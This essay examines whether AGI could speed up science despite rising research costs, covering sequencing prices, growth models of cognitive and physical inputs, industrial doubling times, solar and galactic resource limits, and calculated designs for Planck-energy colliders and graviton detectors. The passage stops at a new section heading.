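The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to around $10 million in 2007 and roughly $500 in 2022. If the cost had halved every two years, as the cost of computing roughly did, it would still have been about $70,000 in 2022.

Most of the saving came from reading many pieces of DNA at once. The machines of 2001 read at most a few hundred fragments at a time, while later ones read millions and then billions. Spescha (2026), in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress*, argues that research on small physical objects benefits from tests that are quick, cheap and easy to run in parallel. Tests on large systems such as economies are slower and more expensive. Sequencing fits this account well, but particle physics fits it less well because it needs enormous machines to study the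 smallest objects of all.

A fall in price like this can change which questions scientists can afford to study. UK Biobank, a British health study, has had the genomes of about 500,000 volunteers sequenced for around £200 million. At the 2001 price, the same work would have cost over $47 trillion, close to half of today's annual world output. About twenty years later, a few companies and public bodies could pay for it.

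Launching space telescopes has also become cheaper. The Space Shuttle cost roughly $50,000 per kilogram carried to orbit, while SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs around $3,000.

Cheaper instruments don't always make the final discovery cheaper. Research productivity for new drugs, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, kept falling until 2007, even though the cost of sequencing had dropped by about 90 per cent by then. It then recovered somewhat. Clinical trials had remained expensive. A genome can suggest which protein a drug should act on, but researchers still have to give the drug to patients and wait for the results.

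### Why research got harder

One explanation for falling research productivity is that researchers answered the easy questions first and left the harder ones. Another, called the burden of knowledge, is that as a field grows, new researchers have to learn more before they can contribute. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and that research teams were growing. The third explanation is institutional. Companies may spend research money on protecting their markets, regulators may ask for more evidence than they used to, and scientists may lose time to grant applications.

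Jones's data on age and team size are better evidence for the burden of knowledge than the stories of lone inventors that people often use to illustrate it. For example, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, quotes Nicholas Bloom saying that one man basically invented the light bulb, while the iPhone took a team of dozens. The comparison is weak because Edison had a laboratory full of assistants and other inventors had made light bulbs before him.

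Institutions probably explain part of the decline, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it. Research productivity fell in chips, crops and drugs, even though chip companies compete worldwide with little regulation of their research, public bodies do a good deal of crop research, and drug companies face strict regulators. The burden of knowledge explains why scientists train for longer and work in bigger teams, but not why a collider needs a longer tunnel. Harder questions could explain both the extra training and teamwork and the longer tunnel. But we usually judge how hard a question is by what it cost to answer, so this explanation is difficult to test.

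AGI would remove most of the burden of knowledge. A human scientist spends more than twenty years in education, and much of that knowledge is lost when the scientist dies. A copy of a trained AI system would have all of the original's knowledge from the start, and one system could hold in-depth knowledge of several fields.

AGI would do less to lower the costs that institutions create. It could write grant applications and regulatory documents in minutes, but a regulator could still require a five-year trial, and companies could also use AI for defensive research. People would have to change the rules and incentives, perhaps with good advice from AGI.

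If questions have become harder, how much AGI would help depends on whether the difficulty lies in the thinking or in the physical inputs. Nobody has worked out how much of the historical decline each explanation accounts for, so we can't calculate how much of it AGI would reverse.

### Why the trend may not continue after AGI

Even if human research kept getting more expensive at a steady rate, research by AGI might not. Instruments today often cost far more than the physical minimum. Lifting the 16 million tonnes of material excavated for the Future Circular Collider 250 metres to the surface would take about 11 gigawatt-hours, or around $1 million of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Cutting the rock would take more energy, but the tunnel's price is in the billions, most of which pays for workers, machines and organisation. Robots run by AGI might therefore make the tunnel much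 cheaper, even if nobody found a better type of collider.

A sudden increase in cognitive labour might achieve less than the historical figures suggest. US research effort rose 23-fold over about eighty years, and AGI might increase cognitive labour by a much larger factor within a few years. Bloom and colleagues note that doubling the number of researchers may produce less than twice as many new ideas, because some researchers will duplicate each other's work. They expect less duplication when the increase is gradual. Research effort has never increased a thousandfold in a decade, so applying their estimates to such an increase would be guesswork.

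The trend of rising costs also comes from a period when researchers' time was expensive, so it often made sense to buy a better instrument instead of paying people to spend years getting more out of an old one. If AGI could do that work cheaply, demand for new instruments might grow more slowly. How far a growing economy could offset rising costs depends on how quickly its resources grow.

The historical record is also a sample of solved problems, so it leaves out the hardest ones. It includes the cost of the LHC, but no final cost for the cancelled Superconducting Super Collider or for larger accelerators that nobody has seriously proposed building.

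## Growth models in which research needs physical inputs

Economists who study long-term growth treat research as production, with researchers and equipment as inputs and new technology as the output. In such a model we can make thinking abundant, keep equipment scarce and calculate how much faster technology improves. Published results range from barely any change for decades to three centuries of progress in ten years. The models differ mainly in how well thinking can replace other inputs and how quickly the supply of those inputs can grow.

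### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will probably follow within ten years. For most of their calculation, research consists only of thinking. A footnote adds physical inputs:

growth rate of technology = α × (C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75 × A^−2.4.

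Here C is cognitive labour, P is equipment and physical labour, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. Research effort is C^0.7 × P^0.3. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so ten times the effort produces about 5.6 times the progress. The last term allows for ideas getting harder to find. When the level of technology doubles, the same effort produces less than a fifth of the growth it did. Both numbers come from Bloom and colleagues.

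The 0.7 comes from US National Science Foundation figures, which suggest that labour makes up about 70 per cent of spending on research and development. In an equation of this form, a laboratory gets the most from its budget by spending 70 per cent of it on the input whose exponent is 0.7, whatever the prices, so the share of spending gives the exponent. But the 70 per cent includes the pay of technicians, whose work is partly physical and belongs in P. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that human labour and cognitive labour aren't the same, but they see no clear reason to lower the figure, because AI could also do some of what laboratories now pay for under other headings.

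Their century of progress is the amount that 100 years would bring at the recent pace. Research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, which in their equation keeps technology growing by 1.25 per cent a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast, effort first has to jump about 21-fold, because of the duplication. It then has to grow by 40 per cent a year, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Together, the jump and the faster growth multiply research effort by about 620 over ten years, which is close to one doubling a year.

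If P stays fixed, cognitive labour has to supply the whole increase, and C must rise by 620^(1/0.7), or roughly 10,000 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse arrive at the same figure more loosely, by rounding up to 1,000 and adding another factor of ten for physical constraints. They expect far more than that. In their cautious scenario, AI becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year and the computing available to run it doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year. In the decade after AI matches human researchers, it rises about ten millionfold. (A later passage gives ten billion for what appears to be the same scenario, but ten million is plenty for the argument.)

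They find that this produces over 300 years' worth of progress in the decade if research is all thinking. Solving the equation above with P fixed gives about 170 years' worth. Physical inputs therefore reduce the acceleration substantially but don't change the conclusion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that a civilisation could work around many physical limits. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science might supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the best ones. People could also run more experiments under AI direction until robots took over the work.

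The point about averages seems the weakest of these. A century's progress in mathematics doesn't amount to a century's progress in technology if engineers need new materials before they can use the mathematics. The point about better experiments is stronger, although it depends on experiments that can run in parallel.

Experiments that have to run one after another are harder to work around. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an equation in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, as it might if extra researchers had little to do but wait for results. With ten million times the effort, technology grows by 19.6 per cent a year, about 13 times the initial 1.5 per cent. That still exceeds the tenfold target, but the equation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They accept that the case is no longer clear under this equation, especially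 once that difficulty is included.

### How easily thinking replaces equipment

MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, the one with the 0.7, makes the strong assumption that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and equipment is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose thinking becomes half as expensive relative to equipment. If the elasticity is 1, laboratories use twice as much thinking per unit of equipment, and each input's share of the budget stays the same. If it is 0.5, they use only about 41 per cent more, and equipment takes up a larger share of the budget.

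A more general formula allows any elasticity σ. If C and P both start at 1, and thinking starts as a fraction a of research costs, research effort is

E = (a × C^r + (1 − a) × P^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes E = 1/(a/C + (1 − a)/P). With P fixed at 1, this is Amdahl's law. The following table shows how much research effort grows when cognitive labour rises a millionfold and physical inputs stay fixed.

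| Elasticity | Effort if thinking starts as half of costs | Effort if thinking starts as 70 per cent of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 35 times |
| 0.9 | 88 times | 1,300 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 16,000 times |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's version is in the bottom right corner of the table, where research effort rises about 16,000 times. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, effort less than doubles, however much thinking is added. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to how far extra thinking can raise effort, though when the elasticity is close to 1 the limit is so high that it hardly matters. Labour's 70 per cent share of research spending is compatible with every row of the last column, so it gives no reason to choose the bottom one.

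Estimating the elasticity requires a case where one input got much cheaper than the others, as computing did. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that each of us has access to 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive. Jones's slides for a talk in May 2026 also show that income from computers has remained a few per cent of the US economy since the 1980s, even though computers have spread everywhere. If computing replaced other inputs easily, businesses should have spent a rising share of their money on it as its price fell.

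This evidence comes from the whole economy, and research might be different. The evidence from research is thin, though *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports an elasticity of substitution near zero between thinking and computing in one of its models of AI research. An elasticity measured over a few years may also understate the long-run elasticity, because laboratories need time to reorganise around an input that has suddenly become cheap.

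### An economy of weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production across the entire economy as requiring a fixed set of tasks, with a low elasticity of substitution between them (0.3). Every task is essential, so unlimited output of one can't make up for a shortage of another. They call these tasks weak links because the scarcest ones limit everything else. People or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines as soon as machines are cheaper.

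This assumption is strong. About two thirds of US output goes to pay workers. Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that pays for cognitive tasks, and that AI becomes infinitely productive at all of them. Total output then rises by less than a fifth if the elasticity is 0.3, but would more than triple if it were 0.75.

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past. They asked a ChatGPT research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge which ones machines were doing in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". According to its answers, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. They combined these answers with official statistics and calculated that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people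 have at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap is at least 9.5 points.

These figures are quite sensitive to the speed of automation. If machines took over tasks at only half the rate in ChatGPT's responses, the minimum gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

In the simulations, a fixed share of output goes to research. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including those that research needs. Jones and Tonetti again took from Bloom and colleagues the numbers for how much harder ideas get to find. They ran two main versions:

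- If machines everywhere improve as they have in private business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be if growth stayed the same.
- If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

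The equations no longer describe a possible economy once they give an infinite income, but growth would be extremely fast before then. In the slow version, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or can never do the last 3 per cent.

The slow version is also close to a threshold. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number, Φ, for how strongly each round of automation feeds the next. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, which they give as

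Φ × n / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and a population growing by 1 per cent a year, the economy eventually grows by 19 per cent a year, though it takes a very long time to reach that rate. Above 1, growth explodes. In the computer version Φ is about 2, and weak links still delay the explosion by some 40 years.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and its results have changed a lot. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* summarises a talk from February 2026 in which Jones and Tonetti attributed about half of past growth to automation. In the March draft, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth in private business since 1950 would have been lost without further automation. Growth in the fast version of the model reached just under 10 per cent in the March draft and 13 per cent in the May slides. The precise dates therefore deserve little weight, but the low elasticity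 implies, whichever draft is used, that a few slow tasks can delay the effects of fast ones for decades.

### Whether AGI would remove the weak links

In this model, the weak links are tasks that people do. One reply is that general AI, unlike earlier machines, would soon do those tasks too. Jones's examples of such tasks are deciding which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, and AGI would by definition do both.

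Jones and Tonetti also list some tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, negotiating a delicate business deal, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Science doesn't need machines that can do the last two, but it does need electricians, so much depends on how soon robots can do skilled physical work in unfamiliar places. AGI alone wouldn't make that possible, because robots also need hands that are cheap, strong and sensitive enough.

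*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to an earlier version of the paper, also criticises the model for spreading innovation across all tasks, when firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks that hold everything else back. The essay adds that decades of data may be a poor guide to AI that works like a digital employee, and that the model doesn't distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas. It proposes adding a stock of digital workers that grows through investment. It acknowledges that "it takes a model to beat a model", but doesn't build the improved one.

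Other economists have built models in which bottlenecks matter less. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This agrees with Jones and Tonetti's fast version. The two sides disagree mostly about how quickly automation will reach the remaining tasks, and much less about what happens after that.

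A more basic limitation of Jones and Tonetti's model is that its scarce input is human labour. Once machines can do every task, nothing in the model remains scarce, because the economy can always turn some of its output into more machines. The model includes no fixed supply of energy or minerals and no experiment that takes forty years. We can use it to estimate how long a shortage of human workers might slow progress, but not to judge whether physical inputs would slow a civilisation that no longer needs human workers. For that, we need to know how fast the physical inputs could grow.

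### How fast industry could double

The supply of workers currently limits industrial growth, because factories can make machines but not the people they need to run them. If AI and robots could replace nearly all human labour, factories and robots could make more factories and robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion. They expect a fairly gradual start, since people would have to help build the first capable robots, but they think output could later double every few years or even every few months.

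MacAskill and Moorhouse base one of their estimates on construction times. A new power plant or advanced factory usually takes one to three years to build, ignoring permit delays, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. They assume that automated factories can build as many new factories as there already are in two years, and that three quarters of them are doing so at any time. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years.

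The other estimate starts from the price of a good humanoid robot, which is about $100,000. If the robot can replace a worker on $50,000 a year and work nearly around the clock, it does about five times the worker's hours, so it is worth around $250,000 a year. After $25,000 for electricity, maintenance and other costs, it pays for itself in less than six months. If owners spent all the income on more robots, the number of robots would double about twice a year.

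The second estimate is much less secure. Today's robots can't do most jobs that pay people $50,000, and the income from each robot would drop as millions of them competed for the same work. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that not all the income would go into new robots, but argue that outside investors would add money until production capacity became the limit. The construction estimate is based on what companies already do, although it leaves out the mines and suppliers that the factories would need.

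Living things show that physics allows much faster growth. In ideal conditions, fruit flies can double their total mass in under a week and duckweed can do so in under 48 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fruit flies, unlike industry, aren't constrained by property rights or planning permission. Flies also feed on sugars that other organisms have made, while industry has to start from ore and rock. So although a complicated machine with a brain and limbs can copy itself quickly, we can't conclude from flies that anyone can build a useful one from metal and silicon.

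Rapid industrial growth would greatly weaken the effect of a low elasticity. In the earlier case with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, a millionfold rise in thinking at most doubled research effort. If physical inputs also double every year for ten years, effort rises about 2,000 times, which is more than the 620 times needed for a century of progress in a decade. If they double every two and a half years, effort rises only 32 times. Growth in physical inputs matters far more here than any further increase in thinking, and the difference between MacAskill and Moorhouse's two estimates determines whether a century of progress fits into a decade.

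### How many levels of discovery the Sun could pay for

We can combine Rescher's thesis of technological escalation with these growth rates in a rough, unpublished calculation. Suppose that each new level of discovery requires ten times the resources of the one before, that thinking requires no resources, and that research always receives the same share of the civilisation's resources. A new level then becomes possible each time resources grow tenfold. If resources double every year, this takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, years.

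Power use can serve as a measure of resources. The world now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun emits about 4 × 10^26, which is about 2 × 10^13 times as much. Growth from today's power use to the Sun's entire output would therefore span 13 orders of magnitude, enough for 13 levels. MacAskill and Moorhouse put human energy use at roughly 0.01 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth and estimate that solar farms in space could capture over a billion times more than Earth receives, which gives much the same result.

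| Resources double every | Time for one level | Time for 13 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 22 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 43 years |
| 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 108 years |
| 23 years (growth of 3 per cent a year) | 78 years | about 1,000 years |

On these assumptions, a civilisation whose resources grow exponentially reaches new levels at a steady pace, even though each level requires ten times the resources of the last. This steady pace matches Rescher's account of the past. If resources doubled every year, the civilisation would reach new levels more than twenty times as fast as it would at today's growth rate.

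Sunlight reaching Earth could provide the energy for only about four of the 13 levels. Generating much more power on the planet by other means would overheat it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would raise its temperature by tens of degrees. The other nine or so levels would therefore require industry in space on a scale nobody has come close to building.

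### When light sets the limit

Exponential growth can't continue once a civilisation uses all of the Sun's output. To get more, it has to reach other stars, and it can't travel faster than light. If it spreads in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it has reached grows as the cube of the time since it set out. With stars spread evenly, its resources grow in the same way:

R ∝ t³.

For resources to increase tenfold, t has to increase by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. Each level therefore takes about 2.2 times as long as the one before.

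The first few levels after the Sun would still come quickly. Our part of the Galaxy has about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, so a sphere with a radius of about 8 light-years contains ten stars, one of 18 light-years contains a hundred, and one of 39 contains a thousand. A civilisation expanding at almost the speed of light would reach the second of these levels about 10 years after the first, and the third about 21 years after the second. It would reach the sixth, which needs a million stars, about 210 years after the fifth. The actual waits would be longer, because most nearby stars are much dimmer than the Sun and building an industry around each one takes time. Sending results or materials back to one place would add further delay.

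The cube rule fails further out because the Galaxy is a thin disc. Once the expanding sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars within reach grows only as the square of time, and each level takes about 3.2 times as long as the last. The cube rule holds again between galaxies, where distances are millions of light-years, until the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than anything can follow.

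A civilisation could reach at most a few billion galaxies, each with something like 100 billion stars, which adds about 20 or 21 levels to the original 13. With yearly doubling, the first 13 would take less than half a century, while the rest would take billions of years. This calculation suggests that if costly discoveries ever become the main limit on a civilisation with AGI, they would do so after exponential growth ends, when resources are already enormous.

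Expansion still helps a good deal. A civilisation that stayed in the Solar System would have to save for its instruments from a fixed yearly budget, so each level would take ten times as long as the last. An expanding civilisation could also save, and its total spending would grow as the fourth power of time, so each level would take only about 1.8 times as long as the last.

### What the calculation leaves out

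Construction time is the most serious omission. The Large Hadron Collider took about 14 years from approval to its first beam. In an economy that doubled every year, four further levels would become affordable in that time. AGI and robots might build much faster, but a signal would take hours to cross an instrument the size of the Solar System, and some measurements take decades however much power is available. Levels could then arrive far more slowly than every 3.3 years, limited by time rather than money.

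The calculation also uses energy as a proxy for all other physical inputs, but a particular material could run short first. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that covering 2 per cent of the oceans with solar panels would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times as much as all known and suspected deposits contain. They expect miners to use lower-grade ore or engineers to find substitutes. This seems reasonable, since Earth's crust holds thousands of times more copper than the panels would need, but either would take effort and energy that the calculation doesn't count.

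The tenfold rise in cost per level is only an illustration. Between the Bevatron and the Large Hadron Collider, each tenfold increase in beam energy raised the price about fourfold after inflation. If each level cost four times as much as the last, output that doubled every year would be enough for a new level every two years, and the Sun's output would be enough for 22 levels. If each cost a hundred times as much, the Sun's output would be enough for only six or seven. The factor needn't stay constant. AGI might find cheaper methods, as physicists did when they began colliding two beams, while an instrument near a physical limit might cost more than any multiple of the previous one.

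The calculation also leaves out the value of what each level reveals. Research might lose some of its share of resources if several levels in a row revealed nothing useful, or if a civilisation preferred to use the energy for its population. Wars, accidents or a decision to stop growing could end the doubling long before the civilisation used all the Sun's output. At today's growth rate, a civilisation that stopped growing after a century would have had enough energy for only one new level.

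## Calculated designs for the largest experiments

Growth rates indicate how soon a civilisation could afford larger instruments, but not what a particular experiment would need. Physicists have calculated this for a few experiments far beyond any present budget. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular machines, used the term "exploratory engineering" for such calculations of what known physics would allow people to build, regardless of present budgets or tools. In 1903, for example, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could leave Earth, but nobody launched a liquid-fuelled rocket until 1926.

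If every part of a design obeys known physics and the designer hasn't missed an obstacle, the machine is possible, and the design's cost is an upper bound on the cost of getting the answer. The real cost may be far lower, because someone may find a better design or a way to get the answer without the machine. Showing that a machine is impossible is harder, because the argument has to cover every design, including those nobody has thought of.

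### A collider at the Planck energy

Physicists expect the quantum effects of gravity to become strong when particles collide at about 10^28 electronvolts, the Planck energy. Nobody has yet confirmed a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and such collisions would test one directly. The Planck energy is about 2 billion joules, roughly what a car's full tank of petrol releases when burned. But a collider has to give all of it to a single particle, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) gives each proton less than a thousand-trillionth as much.

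In a straight accelerator, the energy a proton gains in electronvolts equals the electric field in volts per metre times the length. Stronger fields therefore allow shorter machines, up to about 10^18 volts per metre. Above that, the field loses its energy by creating electrons and their antiparticles out of empty space. Zimmermann (2018), in *Future Colliders for Particle Physics*, calculated that a machine at this limit could reach the Planck energy in about 10^10 metres, about 26 times the distance to the Moon. He gives the same size for a ring, whose magnets would be about 500 million times as strong as the LHC's.

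This figure is closer to a minimum size than to an upper bound on cost, because the calculation assumes ideal fields. In *Some Speculations on the Ultimate Planck Energy Accelerators*, Casher and Nussinov considered what ordinary matter could sustain. The table below combines their lengths with Zimmermann's.

| What limits the field | Volts per metre | Length for the Planck energy |
|---|---|---|
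| Sparks at small defects in present equipment | a few million | about 300,000 light-years |
| Atoms in the machine lose their electrons | 10 billion | about 100 light-years |
| Empty space breaks down | 10^18 | about 10^10 metres |

### Whether anyone could build one

Casher and Nussinov doubted that any accelerator could reach the Planck energy. Rings fail because charged particles radiate energy when their path bends, and this loss rises steeply with the particles' energy. Casher and Nussinov calculated that even in a ring with a radius of 10^26 metres, comparable to the observable universe's, a Planck-energy proton would lose all its energy in 10^-14 of a turn. Zimmermann's estimate for a ring covers only the bending of the beam and omits this loss.

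A straight machine avoids most of the radiation but has other problems, which Casher and Nussinov describe in a later paper, *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?* The tube around the beam would have to be about 1,000 kilometres wide, with walls about as thick. Otherwise the proton's electric field would create particles in the walls, draining the proton's energy. A tube of that width and 100 light-years long would weigh more than 20,000 Suns.

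The proton would also have to stay within about 10^-11 metres of a straight line, a tenth of the width of an atom. Nobody could correct its path along the way, because it would travel so close to the speed of light that a warning signal sent at the same moment would be at most about 10^-20 metres ahead of it by the end.

Another of their arguments doesn't depend on the strength of materials. The energy a particle can gain is proportional to the strength of the machine's field times the size of the region the field fills. The energy stored in the field is proportional to the strength squared times the size cubed. If this energy exceeds an amount proportional to the region's size, the region collapses into a black hole. Strength times size therefore can't exceed a fixed value, however large the machine is, and this limits a proton to about a twelfth of the Planck energy.

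The argument assumes that the field fills a region about as wide as it is long. At Zimmermann's field strength, a ball 10^10 metres across would hold as much energy as the mass of 13 million Suns, and it would collapse. A tube of the same length but only a metre wide would hold about as much energy as the Sun emits in three years, far too little to make it collapse. *SETI at Planck Energy* (Lacki, 2015) also suggests thin tubes as a way around the limit, but warns that they might be unstable. The pressure on the walls would be trillions of times what any ordinary material can withstand, so something other than ordinary matter would have to confine the field.

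Casher and Nussinov examined an accelerator made of black holes, which the physicist William Unruh had suggested. Two black holes orbiting two heavier ones would fling a particle back and forth, and it would gain energy on each pass. The particle would need about 54 passes, and any error in aim would grow roughly tenfold each time, so the first aim would have to be accurate to one part in 10^50. Quantum uncertainty rules this out.

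This is a list of failed designs, and Casher and Nussinov acknowledged that they had found no single principle behind the failures. One of their calculations also appears to be wrong. They considered carrying the accelerator on a rocket, so that the rocket's motion would add to the particle's energy. They calculated that accelerating a 100-kilogram laboratory to 99.5 per cent of the speed of light would take a starting mass of 10^17 Suns, even if the rocket turned its fuel entirely into light. Conservation of energy and momentum gives a starting mass of about 2 tonnes, or 20 times the final mass.

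The mistake matters because Lacki's main reply concerns fast-moving matter. Astronomers have strong evidence that gamma-ray bursts, which are huge explosions in distant galaxies, throw out matter at extreme speeds. To an outside observer, a particle carried along has 100 to 1,000 times the energy it has within the flow. An accelerator moving with the flow could therefore give a particle far less than the Planck energy, and we would still measure the particle at the Planck energy. Lacki concludes that physics allows Planck energies, though reaching them would be extremely difficult. However, the flow's speed adds nothing to the energy of collisions between particles inside it, so a collider would need two flows meeting head-on.

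The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions. Zimmermann assumes that someone can produce and hold the strongest possible field. Casher and Nussinov mostly assume ordinary matter that isn't already moving near the speed of light. Lacki allows for civilisations that can engineer neutron stars and black holes. Nobody has a complete design, so we don't know whether a Planck-energy collider is possible.

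### The energy needed for one useful collision

Even a working accelerator would need two colliding beams, as the LHC does. For a single beam hitting a stationary target, Lacki gives the usable energy as roughly √(E × mc²), where E is the moving particle's energy and mc² is the energy in the mass of the particle at rest. For a Planck-energy proton striking another proton, this is

√(1.2 × 10^28 × 9.4 × 10^8) ≈ 3 × 10^18 electronvolts.

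(A more exact formula adds a factor of √2.) The result is about 250,000 times the LHC's collision energy, but less than a billionth of the Planck energy.

With two beams, nearly all the collisions would be uninteresting. Two protons at this energy present a target of about 2 × 10^-24 square centimetres for collisions of any kind, but only about 3.3 × 10^-65 for an event that reveals Planck-scale physics. Each uninteresting collision wastes about a tenth of the Planck energy. One useful event therefore takes at least

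0.1 × (2 × 10^9 joules) × (2 × 10^-24 / 3.3 × 10^-65) ≈ 10^49 joules.

The Sun would take about 10^15 years to emit that much energy. The real figure would be higher, because each proton's energy is split among its quarks and gluons.

Colliding neutrinos would waste much less energy than colliding protons, because neutrinos hardly ever interact in uninteresting ways. Lacki puts the minimum energy for neutrinos at about 4 × 10^38 joules, or 33,000 years of the Sun's output, which is about 30 billion times less than for protons. But neutrinos have no electric charge, so a machine can't accelerate or steer them directly, and his figure doesn't include the energy lost in producing the beams.

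These results put the collider in the range that Gooen thought unlikely, between 1 and 99 per cent of a civilisation's resources. For a civilisation that used the Sun's whole output for a million years, one event in a neutrino collider would take about 3 per cent of that energy. One event in a proton collider would take a billion times the Sun's output over that period, but only 10 per cent of the output of ten billion Suns, which is roughly the energy available to a civilisation using a whole galaxy. The choice of particle alone changes the energy needed by ten orders of magnitude. This supports Gooen's view that the resources needed for science could vary enormously, but it leaves the energy needed for this experiment very uncertain.

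A civilisation could also collide particles at less than the Planck energy. In Lacki's formula, the energy needed for one useful event is proportional to the cube of the collision energy. At a thousandth of the Planck energy, or about 10^25 electronvolts, proton collisions would need a billionth as much energy per useful event, or about a million years of the Sun's output.

### Cheaper evidence about the Planck scale

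Natural processes accelerate particles to much higher energies than people can. The most energetic cosmic rays on record had about 3 × 10^20 electronvolts. When one hits a proton in the atmosphere, the usable energy is about 40 times that of an LHC collision, but still far below the Planck energy. Such particles are also rare. Fewer than one above 10^20 electronvolts reaches each square kilometre of Earth per century.

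Some theories predict cosmic strings, extremely thin threads of energy left over from the first moments after the Big Bang. These strings could emit Planck-energy particles. Nobody knows whether they exist, and Lacki notes that observations already strongly constrain such theories.

Precise measurements can test some ideas about the Planck scale without reaching it. One idea is that light of higher energy travels more slowly, by a fraction equal to its energy divided by the Planck energy. This tiny difference adds up over billions of years. In 2009, physicists using the Fermi space telescope timed the light from a gamma-ray burst about 7 billion light-years away. The effect should have delayed the most energetic light by more than half a second, and their timing ruled out the simplest version of the idea. The test used one satellite, which has also done much other work, but it settled only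 one narrow question.

Planck-energy colliders would give off neutrinos of extreme energy, so Lacki used the limits on such neutrinos to investigate whether other civilisations have built any. He estimated that long-lived colliders using a galaxy's power must be at least 100 million light-years apart on average, if they radiate in all directions. This might mean that civilisations don't find the experiment worth the resources, or only that there are very few civilisations.

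It's hard to name a practical decision that depends on the result. An effect that appears only once in 10^41 collisions, at energies nobody else can produce, is unlikely to be useful in a machine. The theory behind it might have consequences at ordinary energies, as quantum mechanics did in electronics. But experiments at those energies could then test them, so a civilisation would need the collider much less.

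### Dyson's question about gravitons

If gravity follows quantum mechanics, gravitational waves should consist of particles called gravitons, as light consists of photons. The physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether any conceivable experiment in the real universe could detect a single graviton. If none could, it would be unclear whether gravitons belong to physics.

In *Can Gravitons Be Detected?*, Rothman and Boughn tried to design an experiment that could be done within roughly the age of the universe. Their detector relies on a gravitational version of the photoelectric effect, in which a graviton knocks an electron out of a hydrogen atom. This almost never happens. In *Aspects of Graviton Detection*, Boughn and Rothman calculated that a hydrogen atom presents a target of about 10^-66 square centimetres to a graviton of the right energy, some 10^50 times smaller than the atom. They also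 found that a standard textbook's figure for how often hydrogen emits gravitons was more than 10,000 times too low, so errors in calculations like these can go unnoticed for decades.

A detector thick enough to stop most of the gravitons entering it would collapse into a black hole. The only option is to send a huge number of gravitons through a very large detector and hope that it absorbs one. The detector can have at most about the mass of Jupiter, because gravity would crush the atoms in anything much heavier.

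The gravitons would have to come from stars, where colliding particles produce them in small numbers. The Sun emits about 80 megawatts of gravitons, a tiny fraction of its total output, and white dwarfs and neutron stars emit far more. Rothman and Boughn found that a Jupiter-mass detector in close orbit around a neutron star might absorb one graviton a century.

Even this assumes that the detector notices every freed electron. They estimated that in a solid ball of hydrogen, only about one electron in a million would get out to a sensor. The wait would then be about 100 million years, but the neutron star would stay hot for only about 100,000 years. A honeycomb with sensors throughout would catch more of the electrons, but it would collapse under its own weight at about a hundredth of the Earth's mass, which is too small to detect anything.

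Background noise is a worse problem, because hot, dense stars also emit neutrinos, which are much more likely than gravitons to interact with the detector. Around a white dwarf, the detector would register 10^33 to 10^34 neutrino events for every graviton event. A shield thick enough to stop the neutrinos would be light-years across and would collapse into a black hole. Rothman and Boughn predicted that nobody will ever detect a graviton in our universe, although they too had found no law of physics that forbids it.

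### A bar of metal instead of a planet

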